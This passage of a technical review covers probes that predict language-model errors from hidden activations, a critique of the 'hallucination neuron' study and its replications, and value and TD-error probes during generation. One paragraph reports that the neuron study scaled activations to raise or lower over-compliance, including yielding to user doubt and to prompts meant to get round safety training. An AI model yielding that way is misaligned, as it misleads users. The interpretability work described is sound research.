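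With logistic regression, a researcher can report each unit's weight alongside that unit's correlation with the probe's output. For unit 2 this correlation is zero, which shows that its weight is only a correction.

### From early probes to the exact answer token

Kadavath and colleagues trained an early predictor of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They added an extra output, called a value head, to a language model and trained it to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They used the value head's estimate at the final token. They also tried training the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the value head.

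In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to detect false statements. Because a statement can be false whoever wrote it, a classifier that separates true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily predict whether a model's own answer will be right.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, returned to the model's own answers and studied where in the answer to place the probe. They let four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer freely on ten data sets, excluded refusals, and trained logistic regressions with an L2 penalty. The tokens that state the answer, which they call "exact answer" tokens, gave the best results in most cases. These are the AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct:

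| Data set | End of question | Last token of reply | Exact answer | Best output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Winobias (pronouns and gender stereotypes) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Math (word problems) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The output scores include the lowest logit among the answer's tokens (a logit is a token's score before softmax) and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct.

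The way Orgad and colleagues located answers to open factual questions could slightly inflate the probe's measured performance. They found right answers by matching them with the reference answer, but used a language model to extract wrong ones. If the two methods mark slightly different tokens, the tokens' position gives the probe some information about whether the answer is correct.

The probes transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each data set and tested it on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but none could be lower because they had replaced any value below 0.5 with one minus that value. Somebody who moves a probe to a new task can't make that correction without knowing whether its predictions have reversed. Even with the correction, the transferred probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the lowest-logit score. The exceptions were mostly between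 tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

They also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognize different patterns of error. The probes easily recognized questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but were much worse at recognizing those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). Probes may therefore detect uncertainty better than they detect confident mistakes, which users are least likely to notice.

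### Forecasts from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their difference-of-means probe at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One rival was a logistic regression on a text embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from the question's wording. The other was the model's own stated confidence. They trained the probe and the text predictor on TriviaQA and then tested them on other data as well. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

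| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the text predictor beat the probe in every model except the largest, so most of the probe's predictive information there was available from the question's wording. The probe did better than the text predictor when the questions changed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe captures the model's own competence, while the text predictor relies on patterns peculiar to trivia questions. This is plausible, but a text predictor trained on the new questions would be a harder test. For questions about cities, even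 a city's population might predict errors well.

No method worked on GSM8K. Directions learned from the smaller data sets were mostly orthogonal to one another, which suggests that some of them reflect features of a single data set. The probe's training labels counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and these replies had the lowest scores, so part of the probe's success comes from predicting when a model will decline to answer.

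The probe gave good results with only about 160 training questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the results from the full training set of 48,540. In code generation, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a probe at the last prompt token, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. Prompt length is a weak baseline, though, because two prompts of the same length can describe very different tasks.

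### Forecasts during reasoning

Once the model has begun to reason, both its activations and its text contain more information for predicting errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also tests its probe on the first 48 tokens of 412 replies that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. However, a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the visible text did better than the surface features, and the probe no longer outperformed every text-based method. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the estimates are imprecise.

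*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a more powerful probe, a small transformer that takes in the activations from every reasoning step so far. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, while a text-based predictor reached 0.78 and 0.77. The gain was statistically reliable but smaller than the margin the study had set. (Value probes, such as those that Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, train, estimate the chance of eventual success as a response unfolds.)

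### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe could predict a model's errors even if the model computes nothing about its own correctness. Activations contain a lot of information about a question's wording. If a model is bad at questions about minor rivers, a probe can learn that the model usually answers such questions incorrectly, just as a person reading the graded answers could.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on it. A high score on these arbitrary labels shows that the probe can memorize. The difference between the probe's scores on the real task and the control task is called selectivity. For correctness, a researcher could toss a coin to choose the label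 for each kind of question, for example labeling all questions about rivers "wrong" and all questions about capitals "right". A probe that does well on these labels can recognize kinds of questions, and it could have predicted real errors in the same way.

Most of these studies rely on a simple probe instead. A linear probe can do less computation of its own than a neural network, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose a difference of means for the same reason. Neither they nor Orgad and colleagues use a control task in their main comparisons. Using a simple probe helps, but a linear probe can still recognize a topic.

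The issue is more pressing for nonlinear probes. On TriviaQA, Derogar Odolou and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.72 with a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.84 with a small neural network on the same activations. The extra 0.12 may reflect information that the linear probe couldn't extract, or relationships between questions and errors that the small network learned during its own training. They report no control task that would help distinguish these explanations.

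Villuri and colleagues give the most thorough answer, though they too use other checks in place of the control task. Their probe predicts whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. In Qwen3 0.6B, it reached an AUROC of 0.964 on argument forms absent from its training data. In the first few layers, where the activations already contain the words, its AUROC was at most 0.60. A predictor that used a separate model's text embedding reached 0.642. A probe that solved the logic from the words alone should have done much better in the early layers.

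They also removed the premises, which makes it impossible to judge whether the conclusion follows. A probe trained on these inputs still scored 0.817, because many of the false conclusions were negated sentences that looked implausible on their own. For conclusions that only swapped the roles of two things, the score was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. The main score therefore depended partly, but not entirely, on wording.

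Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only an association. In *Probing Classifiers* (2022), a review of the method, Belinkov warns that a probe can extract information the model does not use to produce its answer.

### Does the probe add anything to the output?

A probe may also be redundant, because the model's output probabilities are usually cheaper to obtain and contain information about error too. The fair comparison gives both methods the same answers and compares their AUROCs:

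| Model and task | Linear probe | Best output score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA (Orgad and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B base model, TriviaQA (Orgad and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA (Derogar Odolou and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA (Derogar Odolou and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| DiffuCoder 7B, code (*A Heckler in the Hidden State*) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
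| Qwen2.5-Coder, code (*A Heckler in the Hidden State*) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, logic (Villuri and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 8B, logic (Villuri and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the rows from Derogar Odolou and colleagues, the probe is at a disadvantage because it uses the residual stream before the answer begins, while the output scores use the finished answer. Even so, the table provides little evidence that activations generally reveal much more than the output does. The large gap for Mistral 7B Instruct disappears in the base model, so chat training may have made the Instruct model's probabilities less informative. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with stated confidence but not with output probabilities, so their results don't show whether the probe reveals more than those probabilities do.

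In the logic experiment, half of the 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to all of them, so its accuracy was 50%, while the probe's was 90%. Comparing these two figures can exaggerate the probe's value by wrongly suggesting that the model had hidden knowledge that only a probe could recover.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". This difference was always positive, which is why the model always answered "yes", but it was usually larger when the conclusion was valid, with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold from zero to a fitted value raised the model's accuracy to 81% without any probe. The probe's AUROC was still 0.076 higher than that of the logit difference, but only 0.008 higher in the 8-billion-parameter model. The probe's target here was the validity of the conclusion rather than the correctness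 of the model's answer, but the two are equivalent for a model that always says "yes".

### Does it add anything to the text?

The third rival is a predictor that uses only the text. Orgad and colleagues did not include one in their main comparison. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. In the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, beat the probes by 12 to 13 points of AUROC. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text. For predictions made before the answer began, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on new argument forms.

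*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar for factual questions. Activations improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best prompt-based predictor, a gain within the noise. The paper argues that a model must represent whether it will refuse, because the model itself determines that, but need not represent whether its answer is correct.

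Another way to separate difficulty from self-knowledge is to predict one model's errors from another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions. In mathematics, a model's own activations predicted its errors no better than another model's activations did. On factual questions, a model's own activations were better predictors for only one of the three models.

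But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a good predictor of Gemma's success is also a good predictor of Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, a model's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but still had no advantage in mathematics.

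This is good evidence that activations contain some information specific to the model's own recall of facts. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the test handicaps the probe that uses the other model's activations. On these questions, any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong prediction.

The most direct test of a probe's practical value is to add its score to a predictor that already uses more easily obtained information. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, this improved on the text-based predictor by a statistically reliable amount. In *Confidence Without Cause*, adding activations to a combination of other signals raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for the gain (−0.001 to 0.137) included zero. In Villuri and colleagues' writing task, combining activations with the ten text features did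 not improve prediction.

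## Hallucination-associated neurons: a study and its re-examination

In December 2025, researchers used an L1 probe to argue that fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's MLP neurons are enough to predict its hallucinations. They concluded from further experiments that these "H-neurons" make a model more likely to comply with a user even when it should object. Other researchers who have since repeated parts of the work generally find that such neurons predict errors on the kind of question used to select them, but disagree about whether changing the neurons affects how often a model is wrong.

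### How the study selected its neurons

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly all ten times without refusing. This filter removes lucky guesses and occasional slips. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer in each reply.

At every token, they measured each neuron's contribution to its layer by

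CETT = |z| × ‖w‖ / ‖h‖

where z is the neuron's activation after gating, w is its column of output weights, h is the output of the whole MLP, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A neuron with an activation of −2 and output weights of length 0.5, in an MLP whose output has length 10, has a CETT of 0.1.

The abbreviation CETT comes from *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), where it stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". They wanted to make models faster by skipping neurons with small outputs. CETT measures the resulting error as the length of the skipped neurons' combined output divided by the length of the full output. In Llama 2 7B, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of only 0.2 and lowered performance by about 1%.

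The H-neuron study applied this ratio to one neuron at a time and interpreted it as the neuron's share of the information flow. The ratio isn't quite a share, because neurons' outputs can cancel each other out. If two neurons write opposite vectors of length 3 and a third writes a vector of length 1, the total output has length 1 and the three CETT values are 3, 3 and 1.

The researchers averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens of the reply, so each reply gave two rows of training data. They labeled the answer row 1 if the answer was wrong, and every other row 0. They chose these labels to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim or to ordinary sentence structure. They then fit an L1 logistic regression and defined H-neurons as those with positive weights.

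The text around the preprint's label equation treats label 1 as a hallucination, but the equation assigns 1 to correct answers. This is probably a misprint, although one sentence in the methods also describes the neurons as more active on faithful answers. If the equation were correct, positive weights would mark true answers. Anyone who reuses the method should first check that the probe's output rises on answers known to be wrong.

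### Predicting errors and changing behaviour

The researchers tested the probe on six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They took one new answer per question from TriviaQA and from two sets they had not used in training, NQ-Open (general questions from the web) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). Half the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports that the probe was more accurate than one using random neurons, by about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open.

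The probe was less reliable on questions about invented entities. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for a probe on random neurons. In this model, the neurons associated with wrong trivia answers were not useful for detecting when the model described something that does not exist, perhaps the clearest kind of hallucination.

The researchers also applied the probes, without retraining them, to the base versions of the models, which had no chat training. The AUROC was above chance for all six models on all three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. They concluded that H-neurons arise during pre-training, when a model learns to predict text.

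To find out what the neurons do, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 (which silences a neuron) to 3 while the model was running. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise in a question, followed a passage that contained made-up facts, or abandoned a correct answer when the user expressed doubt. They also tried prompts designed to get round safety training. Broadly, the models complied more when the activations were increased and less when they were reduced.

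A model that answers from a passage containing false information may be doing what the user wanted, so compliance is not the same as factual error. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, point out that the original scaling effects concern over-compliance, not factual accuracy. The original researchers themselves concluded that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination.

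### Problems with the design

Every question in the training data has either ten right answers or ten wrong ones, so a neuron that responds to obscure people and places would separate the two groups well, even if it had no part in producing false answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question could test for this, but the filter removes every question that has both. The result for base models doesn't rule it out either, because a question that is obscure to the chat model was probably obscure to the base model too.

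The contrast between answer tokens and other tokens may also lead the regression to select the wrong neurons. Of the 4,000 rows, 1,000 come from wrong answers, 1,000 from right answers and 2,000 from other tokens. A neuron that was equally active on every answer token and inactive on all others would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its correlation with the label would still be 0.58, because it separates wrong answers from the 2,000 rows of other tokens, and the regression could well give it a positive weight. The researchers' accuracy tests would not reveal this, since they used only answer tokens, where the neuron's value is constant.

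The researchers would still have scaled such a neuron up and down with the others. A neuron that is active whenever a model commits to an answer might affect how readily the model complies, so some of the effect on compliance could come from neurons that carry no information about truth. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by scaling only the neurons that separate right answers from wrong ones on the answer tokens alone.

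CETT also discards the sign of a neuron's contribution. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on every wrong answer and −2 on every right one, and the MLP's output always has the same norm. The activation separates the answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the CETT values are identical, so their AUROC is 0.5. The search would miss this neuron even though it pushes the residual stream in opposite directions in the two cases.

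Vankadaru and colleagues compared CETT with a simpler measure, the output of a neuron's gate, in their four models. The best detection AUROCs from the two measures never differed by more than about 0.005, but the measures mostly picked out different "hallucination neurons". The overlap they report between the 500 highest-ranked neurons on each measure works out at only 45 to 70 neurons.

The strength of the L1 penalty determines how many neurons the probe keeps. The researchers chose the value that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's own accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They wanted to leave out neurons that the model needs for other purposes. This is sensible if the aim is a safe intervention, but it favours small sets, because suppressing a few neurons rarely does much damage. The selection rule is therefore part of the reason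 that H-neurons make up less than 0.1% of the total. Good TriviaQA accuracy under suppression is also not independent evidence about the neurons, because the researchers selected for it.

Vankadaru and colleagues used a different setup and got a very different number. With around 20,000 graded answers per model, their L1 probes kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons from a single layer, or 15 to 27% of that layer's neurons.

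### A replication with five checks

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* re-examines the study most directly, repeating the neuron selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. It uses 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. As in the original study, the training data included only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers.

Unlike the original study, which labelled by token, the replication labelled whole replies as right or wrong, an approach its researchers describe as stricter. It also differed in counting refusals as wrong answers, so a question that the model declined all ten times would go into the "hallucinated" group. Some of the selected neurons may therefore be associated with refusals.

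The probes kept between two and nine neurons in each case, out of 348,160:

| Questions | Gemma 3 4B: neurons | Gemma 3 4B: AUROC | MedGemma 4B: neurons | MedGemma 4B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

These are impressive results for so few neurons, at least on the first two sets. (A separate run on NQ-Open with Gemma gave 0.702, so the AUROCs can vary quite a lot from run to run.)

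The replication's claim to exceed the original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ goes too far, because the two studies define the "gap" differently. The replication's gap is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gap is the accuracy of the H-neuron probe minus the accuracy of a probe on random neurons. For example, a detector that is right on 75% of a balanced set of answers has an AUROC of 0.83 if its scores follow bell curves of equal width on right and wrong answers. If a probe on random neurons is right 60% of the time, the same detector's gap is 0.33 by the replication's definition and 0.15 by the original one. A fair comparison would need the accuracy of a probe on random neurons in the replication.

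The main contribution of the replication is a protocol of five checks on whether a sparse probe has found special neurons or just convenient ones. Detection requires only that the selected neurons predict errors on new data. Localization also requires that other neurons could not have served equally well, and most of the checks look for such substitutes. Three of them use the training data for a single set of questions. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, with a second TriviaQA run that selected ten neurons instead of nine:

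| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7, in either direction, with a neuron outside the set | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | more than about 30% |
| Average overlap between sets selected from resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | below 0.7 |
| Share of the selected neurons that also rank highest under an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% | below 50% |

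Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 are closely correlated with at least one neuron that the probe left out. L1 selection becomes arbitrary when neurons are correlated like this.

The resampling check draws five new training sets from the original data, with replacement, and selects neurons from each. The overlap between two selections is the number of neurons they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six. Selections from new questions would probably overlap less, because the resampled training sets have many questions in common.

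The comparison with L2 is harder to interpret. If a hundred near-copies of a neuron carry a strong signal of error and a separate neuron carries a weak one, L1 may keep one of the near-copies and give it a large weight. L2 divides that weight among all hundred, so each may rank below the separate neuron. The two rankings then disagree even though the neuron L1 kept predicts error well. Low overlap is therefore a sign of correlated neurons, which the first check measures more directly. The protocol's researchers also describe their thresholds as rough guidelines, so a result's distance from a threshold is more informative than which side it falls on.

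Another check is to repeat the selection on different questions and models. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, whereas random lists of that size would share about 0.0002 on average. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. One neuron in layer 16 appeared in the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections for Gemma and in the BioASQ selection for MedGemma. It is a good candidate for closer study, although the two models are not independent, because MedGemma derives from Gemma. Random lists are also a lenient comparison. Unless the researcher rescales the columns, an L1 penalty favours neurons whose values vary widely, and these may be the same neurons on any task.

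The probes carried over to new questions better than this overlap would suggest. The probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the neurons selected separately on the two datasets had none in common. This is good evidence of redundancy, since quite different neurons can identify many of the same errors. The thresholds carried over badly, however. The same probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) was only 0.540, so using it on new questions would require some graded answers to reset the threshold.

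### Suppression made the answers worse

The remaining check is an intervention. In Gemma, silencing the nine neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.496 to 0.472. In MedGemma, silencing seven neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 0.486 to 0.477. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* presents these drops as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. They may be, but if the neurons cause false answers, silencing them should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it.

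The original interpretation could still hold if the neurons make the model answer when it would otherwise refuse. For example, suppose a model answers 500 questions and gets 248 right (an accuracy of 0.496). Silencing the neurons turns 40 of the answers into refusals, of which 12 would have been right and 28 wrong. Accuracy drops to 236 out of 500 (0.472), but false answers also drop, from 252 to 224. If the grader counts refusals as wrong, this effect looks the same as ordinary damage to the model's recall.

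The amplification results give some reason to doubt this defense. If the neurons promote answering, doubling their activations should replace refusals with guesses, and a few of those guesses should be right. Instead, accuracy fell slightly in Gemma, to 0.490. In MedGemma it fell to 0.467, a larger drop than under suppression. Both suppression and amplification made both models worse, as one might expect if changing the neurons simply disrupted a computation the models need. The replication did not test whether the models' general abilities also suffered.

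It is also unclear how much of the fall in accuracy is specific to these neurons. The results include a "random baseline" of 0.482 for Gemma, which the text does not define. It is probably the accuracy after silencing random neurons from the same layers, because the protocol includes that comparison. If so, silencing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and silencing H-neurons lowered it by 2.4, a difference of one point. MedGemma's random baseline is 0.504, which would mean that silencing random neurons raised its accuracy by 1.8 points. That change is twice the size of the 0.9-point fall from silencing the selected neurons, so the fall is weak evidence that those neurons have a distinct effect.

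The reported significance tests do not resolve this, because they compare suppression only with the unaltered model. They use McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. With 500 questions, Gemma's fall of 2.4 points is a net loss of 12 answers, which would give the reported p-value of below 0.001 only if every changed answer went from right to wrong. The test probably pools the five random seeds, which would give 2,500 answers. If the seeds reuse the same questions, those answers are not independent and the p-value is too small.

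### Other tasks

Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether the neurons generalize beyond factual questions. They selected neurons in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks: trivia, legal cases, financial news sentiment, school science, moral judgements and detecting vulnerable code. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for selection and 0.563 on the other tasks. Their version of CETT keeps the sign of the activation and does not divide by the length of the MLP's output, so they did not replicate the original method exactly.

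Some probes did much worse than chance on a new task. In Nemotron-Mini 4B, for example, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons predict errors in one field and correct answers in another because the mechanisms of hallucination conflict. A simpler possibility is that, because both tasks have two possible answers, a neuron may be active whenever the model is about to give one of them, such as "yes". Its activity would then correlate with errors on code if the model answers "yes" too readily there, and with correct answers on moral judgements if the model's "yes" answers are mostly right.

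Together with the replication, in which the TriviaQA probe reached 0.868 on BioASQ, these results suggest that the neurons carry over between sets of factual questions but not to other kinds of tasks. Many errors on those other tasks, such as misjudging the tone of a financial headline, aren't hallucinations in the usual sense.

Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons' activations in three of the models, using 200 held-out questions per task. Silencing the neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, opposite to the expected direction and well within chance (p = 0.32). Tripling their activations changed it by 0.06 points. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are associated with errors but do little to cause them.

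Vankadaru and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for medical questions. They changed the activations of the selected neurons, and of random ones for comparison, at the layer where detection worked best. Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for the random ones, and the interval for the difference just included zero. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 16 pairings of a model with a data set showed a significant effect on correctness. Some of these tests had little power because they included fewer than 50 wrong held-out answers.

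They also found that the choice of neurons hardly mattered for detection once a probe had about 300 of them. The selected neurons had a clear lead only in groups smaller than about 50. This looks like strong evidence against localization, but the pooled data make it weaker than it seems. The four sets of questions have very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA, for example, got about 75% of one set of exam questions wrong but only 7% of a set of automatically generated research questions. A probe can therefore score well just by recognizing which set a question comes from. The last column below gives the AUROC of a detector that knows only this, calculated from the published error counts:

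| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Data set alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

For PMC-LLaMA, the probe predicts hardly better than knowing which data set a question came from. A probe on any few hundred neurons can probably distinguish exam questions from questions about research abstracts, which would explain why random neurons do as well as selected ones. The Llama 3.1 8B results are much better evidence of redundancy, because that model's probes clearly detect something beyond the source of the question.

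### Evidence that suppression can help

At least one later study did report success with suppression. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked models to list academic references from memory and checked each reference's author, title, venue, year and identifier. They then searched Qwen2.5 32B, a considerably larger model than those in the other follow-up studies, for neurons associated with errors in each field. They report that amplifying these neurons increased errors and that suppressing them improved accuracy, while suppressing random neurons did not.

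Their selection method addresses some of the original's weaknesses. It uses an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties and so tends to keep correlated neurons together. It also uses stability selection, which repeats the fit on different samples of the data and keeps only the neurons that appear often. The neurons were also chosen for one kind of mistake, which seems sensible because Chen and colleagues' linear probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others.

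The result may depend on the task as much as on the method. Chen and colleagues required every reference to follow a fixed format with all five fields, which gives a model little opportunity to refuse. A gain in accuracy is therefore more likely to reflect better recall than greater caution. But the result comes from one model on one unusual task, and even this model named the authors correctly in at most 16% of its references. A useful next step would be to apply the same selection method to ordinary factual questions and count refusals separately.

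## Tracking success and error while a response is generated

The studies of hallucination-associated neurons gave each answer a single score, which doesn't show whether a long response started well, went wrong halfway or recovered. To relate activations to success within a response, researchers need a measure of performance that can change from one step to the next.

### State value and temporal-difference error

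Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, provides two such measures. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The state s_t is the question plus everything the model has written up to step t. Its value is the model's chance of success if it continues from there:

V(s_t) = probability that the final answer is right, given s_t

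One way to estimate the value is to stop the response at that point, have the model finish it many times, and work out the share of right answers. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the change in value from one step to the next:

δ_t = V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

(Many studies first multiply V(s_t) by a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1. This makes little difference here.)

A response might have a value of 0.4 at the end of the question, 0.8 after the first paragraph and 0.3 after the second. The first paragraph has a TD error of +0.4, perhaps because the model found a useful substitution. The second has a TD error of −0.5, perhaps because the model dropped a minus sign. If the final answer is wrong, the value falls to 0, giving a final TD error of −0.3. The three TD errors add up to −0.4, which is the result (0) minus the initial value (0.4).

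Activations can contain information about the value before the model writes a step, but the TD error depends on the step itself. If the values are exact, the TD error after any given state is zero on average. For example, from a state with a value of 0.3, the final answer is right three times in ten (an error of +0.7) and wrong seven times in ten (an error of −0.3), so the average error is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. A unit's activation before a step therefore can't correlate with the coming TD error, and only a unit that responds to what the model has just written can.

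### A probe for expected success

Xu and colleagues searched for both quantities in the coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. They call the coordinates that predict the value "value neurons" and those that predict the TD error "dopamine neurons". The names come from neuroscience, where dopamine cells signal rewards that are better or worse than expected. Xu and colleagues say the analogy refers to the neurons' role in the computation and does not imply a biological correspondence.

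Xu and colleagues' value probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer that estimates the value from all the coordinates of one layer at one token. They trained it by minimizing the sum of the squared TD errors over each response, with the actual result as the final value. Most of the experiments use two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that were further trained with reinforcement learning.

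Taken literally, this objective makes the estimates too close together. Suppose a state with a value of 0.5 leads equally often to states with values of 0.9 and 0.1. Minimizing the squared errors gives estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two later states, because smaller jumps between estimates add less to the total error. Standard TD learning avoids this by treating the later estimate as fixed during each update.

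Xu and colleagues tested how many coordinates the probe needs by removing those whose weights into the hidden layer had the smallest total size. They used the value estimate at the end of the question to predict whether the answer would be right. The AUROC barely changed even after they removed 99% of the coordinates, which left about 36 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They found the same pattern in models from other families and on science questions, coding and instruction following.

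Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the value probe's AUROC was a modest 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the linear probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had proposed and 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, question length beat the value probe on both sets. Xu and colleagues report the value probe's results at whichever level of pruning worked best, which slightly inflates its score. Its lead over the linear probe may come from its hidden layer, which lets it learn nonlinear relationships, rather than from the choice of coordinates.

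All of these scores come from early layers (2 to 4) at the end of the question, where activations are the same for every sampled answer. Villuri and colleagues found that early layers carried little information about validity beyond the wording, so the value probe may mainly recognize kinds of questions that the model often gets wrong. At the last token of the response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8 on another set of mathematics problems. By then the activations can reflect the complete answer, including any sign that the model got stuck.

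The pruning result shows that the probe works without the other coordinates. It does not establish localization, because a new probe trained on 36 random coordinates might have done nearly as well. The evidence that the selection is stable is stronger. The top 1% of coordinates in the original Qwen2.5 7B and in a version trained with reinforcement learning had an overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.005 for random selections. Each list had 36 coordinates, so the two lists shared about 16.

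### Zeroing the value coordinates

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of coordinates in one layer to zero while the 7-billion-parameter model solved the problems in MATH500. Its normal accuracy was 75.2%. The table gives its accuracy after each intervention:

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked by the value probe | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
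| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Highest-ranked by a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Largest weights in the MLP's output matrix | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| Highest-ranked by Wanda | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

(Wanda is a method for shrinking networks that multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the activations it receives.)

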